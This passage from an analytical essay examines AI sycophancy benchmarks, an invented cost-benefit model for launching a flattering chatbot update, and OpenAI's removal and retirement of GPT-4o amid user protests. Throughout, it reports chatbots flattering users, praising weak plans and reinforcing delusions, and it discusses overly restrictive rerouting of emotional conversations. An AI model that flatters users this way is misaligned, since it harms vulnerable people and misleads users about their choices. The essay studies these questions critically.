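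Pulipaka and colleagues call this the "paternalism trap", though little of it was paternalism in the sense used by Dworkin or Shiffrin. The models tried to take a decision away from the user in at most three scenarios per run. Mostly they ignored what people had said about their feelings, or got it wrong. Someone who has just said they are afraid of losing their job may still find this kind of response worse than being overruled.

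A developer that measured only sycophancy would have seen the accuracy instruction as an unqualified success. The sycophancy section of OpenAI's GPT-5 card has this weakness because it gives no corresponding score for coldness. The two faults can also vary separately, so a model does not have to be cold to be fairly candid. Without special instructions, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 were about equally sycophantic (27.4% and 26.2%), but Grok failed on validation in 26.4% of scenarios and GPT-6 Astra in only 0.9%.

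The balanced instruction's success is less certain than it looks, because the researchers adjusted it by hand to do well on their own test. It also reduced sycophancy less than the accuracy instruction did on all four models, by 5 to 18 percentage points. A developer would still have to decide how much sycophancy to tolerate for the sake of warmth.

A single instruction in the system prompt removed most of the sycophancy from some of these models. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's view that prompts have a limited effect, but OpenAI was comparing prompts with retraining, and it was writing about models from 2025. Newer models may follow instructions more closely. The benchmark does not show how much a prompt could have reduced HH's sycophancy, or whether training a model against sycophancy makes it as cold as telling it to be accurate does.

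The benchmark's users were simulated, like those in most such tests, and its scenarios put more pressure on the models than an ordinary chat would. Repeating the test moved validation scores by 4 to 11 points, so small differences in those scores mean little. But Gemini's rise of 36 points is far outside that range, and a shorter accuracy instruction also raised validation failures in three of the four models the researchers tried it on. Developers have good reason to test for both faults before releasing a correction.

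Sycophancy grew as conversations went on, with 94% of failures occurring after the model's first reply. If failures were spread evenly over five replies, 80% would occur after the first, and the simulated users were following plans to keep pushing, so the test's design partly explains the increase. But people also push back in real conversations. A launch test that examines only a model's first reply would miss most of these failures.

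### A numerical case

This example uses invented numbers to show how these choices interact. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and a single default version. In a trial, 54% of users prefer a warmer, more flattering new version, and 46% prefer the old one. The new version would also seriously harm 1 user in 10,000, or 50,000 people, for example by causing a psychotic episode or the loss of their savings.

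Count each person's preference as worth one unit. Launching the update for everyone gives 270 million people the version they like better and takes it away from 230 million, for a net gain of 40 million units. If H is the average cost of a serious harm, measured in the same units, then launching does more good than harm only when

H < 40,000,000 / 50,000 = 800

Suppose the average person would pay a dollar to have their preferred version until the next update. The launch would then be worthwhile only if the average serious harm were no worse than losing $800, and few people would accept a psychotic episode for that amount.

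The threshold is lower if people's approval overstates what they gain. If only a quarter of the approval on each side reflects real benefit, the net gain falls to 10 million units and the threshold to 200.

Flattery is more likely to inflate approval of the flattering version, which makes a bigger difference. If approval of the old version is sound, the update loses its lead once about 15% of its own approval is mistaken. Suppose users, on reflection, withdraw 40% of their approval of the update and 10% of their approval of the old version, as in the invented survey described earlier. The update then loses by 207 million to 162 million, even without counting the people it harms.

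If the update is optional, people who prefer the old version can keep it, so nobody's preference counts against the update. People at risk also avoid the update unless they turn it on. If 30% of them turn it on, 15,000 remain exposed.

| Decision | Net gain in units | People seriously harmed | Highest harm per person at which it is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch for everyone | 40 million | 50,000 | 800 |
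| Launch for everyone, a quarter of the approval real | 10 million | 50,000 | 200 |
| Offer as an option that everyone who prefers it turns on | 270 million | 15,000 | 18,000 |
| Offer as an option that one in five of them turns on | 54 million | 15,000 | 3,600 |
| The same, a quarter of the approval real | 13.5 million | 15,000 | 900 |

With these numbers, the option is better than launching for everyone, because more people get what they want and fewer are harmed. Whether it is also better than withholding the update depends on how bad the harm is. A company that counts each serious harm as 5,000 units should offer the option if nearly everyone who would enjoy the update finds the setting, but not if only a fifth do.

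The result also depends on the 30% figure, which may be too low because people at risk may be especially fond of praise. If 90% of them turned the update on, 45,000 would remain exposed, and the option would protect few of them. The developer would then need other safeguards, such as keeping the setting from minors or suspending it when a conversation shows signs of a crisis.

Speed matters once an update is out. If the 50,000 cases would build up evenly over 90 days, about 556 would occur each day. A developer that rolls back after four days allows about 2,200 of them. If it instead leaves the update in place for six weeks while training a better one, it allows about 23,000. That difference is a strong reason to roll back first and retrain afterwards, even though a rollback also removes the update's improvements.

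Unfortunately, the developer is least likely to know how much harm an update does, which matters most. A trial in which about 1,200 people choose between the two versions has an 80% chance of detecting that 54% prefer one of them. But if an update raised the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania from OpenAI's estimate of 7 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000, a trial would need about 1.2 million users on each version to have the same chance of detecting the increase.

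A small A/B test can therefore show clearly which version users prefer, but good results are no evidence that an update is safe for the few people it might hurt badly. This is also the best practical argument for letting testers' doubts block a launch. An expert who reads one reply congratulating someone on stopping their medication can recognize the danger without data from a million users.

### What the sums leave out

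Counting each preference as one unit treats a user who barely notices the new tone the same as one who can't stand it. If the 46% dislike the flattery twice as much as the 54% enjoy it, launching for everyone causes a net loss of 190 million units even if it harms nobody. Developers can't detect this from a trial that records only which version people chose, but they might if they also ask people how much they care.

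The old version can also harm people, for example by lacking the warmth that some Reddit users credited with saving their lives. If the update seriously harmed 50,000 people but spared 20,000 others a comparable harm, the net figure would be 30,000, and the threshold for launching would rise from 800 units to about 1,333. A cold correction could harm people in distress if the chatbot ignores their distress. Developers are more likely to hear about the people an update hurt than about those it helped, because people who were helped have no reason to complain.

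User approval leaves out the other people in users' lives. The sister who receives an accusing message may not be one of the 500 million users, in which case nobody asked for her preference. A marriage that ends because of bad advice affects both spouses, and perhaps their children.

Adding these things together also raises a moral objection, because enough slightly nicer chats could then outweigh any number of ruined lives. Many people would reject that, since each user who loses the update gives up very little, while someone who suffers a psychotic episode may lose a job, a home or a relationship. On this view, the developer should compare the strongest complaint that any one person could make about each decision. Someone who would have enjoyed the praise has a much weaker complaint than someone it helped drive into a crisis.

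That view is also incomplete. Every widely used product contributes to a few serious harms, and a chatbot that never hurt anyone would probably have to refuse to discuss health, money or relationships. The number of people affected has to matter too. It seems reasonable to give serious harms extra weight and to ask whether the developer could get most of the benefit more safely, here with a warm model that does not praise weak plans.

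The sum also leaves out whether anyone authorized the launch or accepted the risk. The widower knows what he is getting and bears any risk himself, while most of the 50,000 people in the example do not know what they are getting, and some are currently unable to judge it. Two updates with the same total could therefore call for different decisions.

Finally, the company that does the calculation usually gains from launching. It can choose a low estimate of the harm or a high value for each preference, and nobody can easily prove it wrong because the harm is hard to measure. Writing the estimates down before the A/B test would make it harder to skew them. In April 2025, OpenAI could have recorded how much flattery it would accept, how many people it thought HH might hurt, and which findings from its testers would stop the launch, and then compared the results with that record.

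## Answering users who object

Most people in the A/B test of HH probably never thought of themselves as choosing a model. A few months later, OpenAI had to deal with users who wanted GPT-4o specifically. They knew it by name, had heard what was wrong with it, and kept asking for it for more than a year. A developer that overrides such users cannot say that they didn't understand what they were choosing.

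### How GPT-4o left and came back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. By Wu's count, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Willison noted that OpenAI gave ChatGPT users no transition period (*The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, 2025). Anyone who reopened an old GPT-4o conversation got replies from GPT-5.

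Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the reaction to GPT-4o's removal the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Within a day, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers. OpenAI would decide how long to keep it by watching how many people used it. On August 12, Altman said that all paying users now had GPT-4o and that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed the model.

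Free users did not get GPT-4o back. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* objected that the $20 monthly fee excluded many vulnerable people, and quoted a Reddit user who blamed OpenAI's changes for a relapse into an eating disorder. The fee is hard to defend as a safety measure, because vulnerable people could still use GPT-4o if they paid. If the model helped them, those who couldn't afford the fee lost that help.

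A few days after the launch, Altman wrote on X that it had been "a mistake" to remove models people depended on so suddenly. OpenAI valued "user freedom as a core principle", according to Storyboard18's *AI dangers*, but also felt responsible for new risks and did not want ChatGPT to reinforce the delusions of someone in a fragile state. OpenAI planned to "treat adult users like adults", which TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* reports would sometimes include pushing back to make sure people got "what they really want".

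Altman worried most about people who felt better after talking to ChatGPT but were drifting away from their long-term well-being, "however they define it". That wording makes users the judges of their own well-being. A developer that accepts this standard has to ask users, over months or years, how they are doing. Altman did not say in his post how OpenAI would do that.

### The rerouting dispute

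In September 2025, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that some replies did not sound like GPT-4o. OpenAI had announced early that month that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI first described this as a safeguard for "acute distress". On September 27, Nick Turley confirmed that it covered "sensitive and emotional topics" in general. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he said that ChatGPT switched models for single messages and would tell users which one was active "when asked".

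Users objected to both the switching and the secrecy. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and wrote that adults should choose a model to fit their own "risk tolerance". Nobody could turn the switching off. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber had paid for GPT-4o but could not keep a conversation on it.

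The complaint about secrecy is easier to judge. On August 8, Altman had promised to make it "more transparent about which model is answering a given query", in an update Willison also reproduced. Seven weeks later, users had to ask which model was answering them. OpenAI could have labeled each rerouted message without making anyone less safe, and this would also have addressed suspicions that the company was moving users to a cheaper model.

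The switching is easier to defend when someone writes that they plan to kill themselves tonight. Almost any delay is then dangerous, and they may be in no condition to choose a model. Feinberg's soft paternalist would step in. But OpenAI selected messages by topic, and most people who write about something emotional are not in crisis. A woman drafting a eulogy for her mother might lose her chosen model halfway through, and in her case the switch did look like the paternalism that users complained about. OpenAI could have told her why it had intervened and let her switch back, and made the switch compulsory only when there were signs of immediate danger.

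Altman conceded part of this in an October post quoted by Marketing AI Institute. The post said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, which made it less useful to many people without such problems. Altman promised to relax the restrictions and to allow erotica for verified adults in December. After criticism, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy to age limits on films, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported. OpenAI would still treat people in a mental health crisis very differently, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*.

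These statements share a principle that most adults decide for themselves and OpenAI protects a small number who can't. The company's actions fit that principle less well. It took GPT-4o from every adult overnight, returned it only to those who paid, and then rerouted messages from adults who showed no sign of being fragile. In late January 2026, it was still "making progress" toward the adult version it had promised for December. Applying the principle depends on telling the two groups apart, which OpenAI's tools mostly could not do.

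### Fifteen days' notice

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It gave three reasons. Newer models offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and let them adjust the tone. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring old models would let OpenAI concentrate on the ones most people used.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts 0.1% of users at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions, so the real number was probably at least twice that. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI counted all users but only subscribers had the option. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

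OpenAI had at least said in advance that usage would decide the matter, though it never named a threshold. But fifteen days hardly seems like "plenty of notice". Business customers had longer. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, they could keep GPT-4o until April 3 in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. Developers who used the model through OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' software to its models, also got more warning.

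| What OpenAI removed | Notice given | Removed | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, the first time | None | August 7, 2025 | 0 days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, the second time | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| The API version that followed ChatGPT's GPT-4o | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 91 days |
| The last two general GPT-4o versions in the API | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 (planned) | 92 days |

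The API dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and the current version of that page. OpenAI promises there at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that the October notice gave only half that and did not explain the difference. The promise was already on the page in August.

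The third row of the table particularly disappointed people who hoped to keep using GPT-4o through the API. Wu explains that OpenAI never released a permanent copy of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT used. The newest permanent copy dates from November 2024, months before HH and GG. The version that had followed ChatGPT's disappeared four days after the retirement, and most supporters lost the model they were trying to save.

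OpenAI's January announcement of the retirement did not mention safety. Safety may well have influenced the decision, since the company had admitted the previous August that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize delusion or emotional dependency, and it was facing lawsuits over deaths. If so, OpenAI should have told users so that they could respond. Otherwise, the retirement was an ordinary business decision, and OpenAI cannot claim credit for protecting anyone. OpenAI kept other versions of GPT-4o in the API for another eleven months, which fits a business decision somewhat better.

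### Who wanted to keep it

Supporters of GPT-4o organized under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is a study of 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user with a companion named Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another, who had used the model as a partner in a creative business, called losing it without notice a huge blow.

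Lai also found that people spoke of rights, consent and having a say in 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice and 15% of the others. They did so in about half of the posts that used words like "forced", though there were only 31 of these. Mentioning a loss of choice made no clear difference to how often people wrote about grief. One user compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and says, "I know what you want!" The overnight removal may therefore have caused a separate grievance, which a slower one could have avoided.

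Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in 46% of the posts that made a demand. They wanted access to the model in 42% and asked for compensation or similar redress in only 1%.

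Neither study can show what most of GPT-4o's users wanted. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that wrote about ten posts each. People who post under a protest hashtag already agree with the protest. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts, and has so far checked only its sorting of the reasons against other coders, on a sample of 200. The gap between 46% and 42% is too small to rely on. Still, many supporters were asking for something OpenAI could have given them without bringing the model back.

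The movement continued after OpenAI withdrew the model. Some users tried to build their own versions by training them on the original. On October 7, 2026, a supporter called BlueBeba asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights as an archive, but not its training data or methods, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Under the proposal, OpenAI would no longer have to run the model. BlueBeba accused the company of calling GPT-4o too outdated to keep but too valuable to let go.

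### How this differs from the April rollback

| | HH, April 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How informed the preference was | Reactions to replies during a short trial or a few days of use | Up to 21 months of use, six of them with GPT-5 as an alternative, and a public argument about the model's faults |
| How many people held it | Unknown, but HH did better than the old version in the trial | About 0.1% of users on a given day |
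| What they lost | A version that was a few days old | Working habits and, for some, a companion |
| Who was at risk if it stayed | Anyone using the default | Mainly people who chose it, and others in their lives |
| What OpenAI gained by removing it | An end to public embarrassment | Fewer models to maintain, and perhaps less legal risk |

GPT-4o's supporters have the stronger case in nearly every row of the table. Their preference was better informed, their loss was greater, and keeping the model as an option exposed far fewer people to harm. The objection that users only clicked a button does not apply to someone who used both models for half a year and paid to keep the old one. Some supporters may still have been mistaken about what they were getting, since the experiments with warning labels suggest that people can know a model tends to flatter and still not notice when it flatters them.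 But OpenAI would have needed evidence about these particular users to claim that they were mistaken.

The objecting users have a much weaker case if judged by their numbers. In April, OpenAI should have distrusted favorable average feedback, whereas in January it used low usage to justify retiring GPT-4o. Low usage is good evidence that few people would miss the model, but it isn't a vote, and neither is a high thumbs-up rate. The 99.9% of users who weren't choosing GPT-4o had not decided that it should go, and most of them had probably just used whatever model ChatGPT gave them.

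### Strong preferences and small numbers

At the dinner Platformer described, Altman stressed that only "a very small percentage" of users were in "parasocial" relationships with ChatGPT, meaning one-sided emotional bonds. Futurism's *To the Curb* reported that he promised GPT-5 a personality warmer than before but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". Focusing on most users is sensible when choosing a default, which has to suit as many people as possible, but it has little bearing on whether to offer an option that nobody else has to use.

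The cost of an option falls on everyone else indirectly, through the computing power and staff time it takes up. Let L be what each supporter loses when the model goes, c what each other user gains, and s the share of users who are supporters. Keeping the model does more good than harm when

s × L > (1 − s) × c

With s at 0.1%, L has to be more than 999 times c, but c may be tiny. If retiring GPT-4o made ChatGPT worth one cent a month more to each of the other users, supporters would each have to value GPT-4o at more than about $10 a month for keeping it to be worthwhile. Many were paying $20, though not for GPT-4o alone. If the improvement was worth ten cents, supporters would have to value the model at about $100. Some of those who described losing their only friend might, but most people who simply preferred its style would not.

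The 0.1% figure does not settle the question by itself. It has to be weighed against the cost of keeping the model, which only OpenAI knows and has not disclosed.

Strong feelings also have limits as an argument, and they support removing a model slowly better than keeping it permanently. Lai warns that people may exaggerate grief or outrage for a public audience. Every popular model will also have users who mourn it. In August 2025, about 200 people attended a funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3, a family of Anthropic models, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. If strong feelings were always enough, a developer could never retire a popular model, and the cost of running old ones would keep growing. A transition of several months has a limited cost and spares the most attached users the worst of the shock.

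### What dependence changes

Some critics thought the campaign proved that OpenAI was right to remove the model. VentureBeat reports the argument that GPT-4o catered to people's preferences so well that they resisted its retirement. A member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts on X as roon, wrote in November 2025: "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." (Wu reproduces the post, which roon later deleted.) *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which tests users' claims that later models had lost their empathy, suggests interpreting #keep4o as grief caused by attachment and "not a rational assessment of capability loss".

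Users' protests are poor evidence that they had become unhealthily dependent on GPT-4o, because they would also protest if it had helped them and its replacement did not. Grief also doesn't prevent people from judging correctly, since a person can mourn a closed clinic and be right that the new one is worse. OpenAI accepted that subscribers had practical reasons for wanting GPT-4o, such as creative work, and changed later models in response.

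Dependence gives a developer a reason to look more closely at users' objections. Someone who has come to rely on a chatbot for comfort may be unable to imagine managing without it, and may therefore overrate how much it helps them. OpenAI could have studied this during the six months when both GPT-4o and GPT-5 were available, by asking a sample of people who moved to GPT-5 how they were doing before and after the switch. Dependence would explain a good part of the protest if most of them felt better after a couple of months, but not if they still felt worse.

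Whatever such a study found, suddenly removing a model does more harm when users depend on it. A doctor who decides that a patient should never have started taking sedatives lowers the dose gradually, because sudden withdrawal can be dangerous. The duty to do so is even stronger if the doctor prescribed the pills. OpenAI was in a similar position because it had made GPT-4o the default, given it a memory, and trained it on what users liked. The psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve as they would for a friend, because they were "losing their support system". Johnson also thought that some isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot.

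So a developer can doubt that users are right to want a model and still have a duty to them to remove it carefully, because whether to remove a model and how to remove it are separate questions. The worse the developer thinks users' dependence on the model is, the more carefully it should remove it, unless keeping the model is so dangerous that delay would do more harm.

It would be better to act before people become attached. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a small study of Japanese and English posts from the first two days of the protest, argues that it is effectively too late to control a model's behavior once attachment has spread. OpenAI rolled back HH in April after four days, when few people could have come to rely heavily on it. The company then left HH's slightly less flattering predecessor in place for months, after which overriding users was much harder.

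### What a developer owes people who object

A developer has obligations to users who object because they have fewer ways to protect themselves than customers usually do. They cannot keep a copy of the model or buy one from another company. But the developer does not have to obey every objector or run a model forever because some people love it.

Users need notice because they have to rearrange things that the developer encouraged them to build. How much they need depends on what they are losing. A programmer has to test a new model, and someone who confides in a chatbot every evening has to find another source of company. Platformer recommended at least several months, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm, and Anthropic had given about two months for Claude 3. Fifteen days is too short for either person, especially after a promise of plenty of notice. It is also odd that OpenAI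 gave developers six times as long, since a business can often switch models by changing a line of code and testing the result. Someone who relied on the chatbot for company had a much harder change to make in two weeks.

Users who object also need the real reasons, including unflattering ones such as cost, because a vague reason leaves them with nothing to do but protest. If OpenAI retires a model because few people use it, supporters can offer to pay more. If the reason is safety, they can suggest a version with safeguards or dispute the evidence.

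Which alternative is suitable depends on what the user lost. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model* illustrates how easily a critic can see one kind of loss and miss another.

In that August 2025 post, Daring Fireball sympathized with a subscriber who had lost a set of models used for different tasks, but wrote of those mourning a companion, "These people need help." The subscriber needs time to compare the old model with the new one. The mourners may need that too, and Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. OpenAI's adjustable tone was a partial answer for both. One user Lai quotes wanted only a chance to say goodbye.

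Saying that users who object need help doesn't answer their objections, though it may be true of some of them. A lonely person can still be right that fifteen days is not plenty of notice. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* found that many users considered Altman's talk of delusion condescending, and that defenders of GPT-5 attributed complaints about its performance to attachment. In Wu's study, about 13% of the posts that made a demand included a protest against this kind of treatment. A company worried about a user can offer help and also reply to their argument.

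A reply to BlueBeba's request could explain why OpenAI can consistently refuse both to keep a model and to release its weights. A model can cost more to run than it is worth and still be useful to competitors. More importantly, a release is permanent. If people in crisis started using copies of GPT-4o, OpenAI could not reroute their messages, fix the model or withdraw it. These are good reasons to refuse, though they are weaker if OpenAI thinks the model is safe enough to sell through its API. OpenAI could also promise to store the weights, so that it could reverse its decision if later research showed that people had lost something valuable. BlueBeba might still disagree, but would know which reasons to argue against.

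A similar dispute is under way over ChatGPT's voice modes. On November 10, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire two older modes on December 11, according to the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026). The petitioners want to keep the older standard mode alongside its replacement, partly because some people rely on the older one for accessibility. The month's notice is twice what GPT-4o's users got, but more notice doesn't help someone who cannot use the new mode and has no working alternative.
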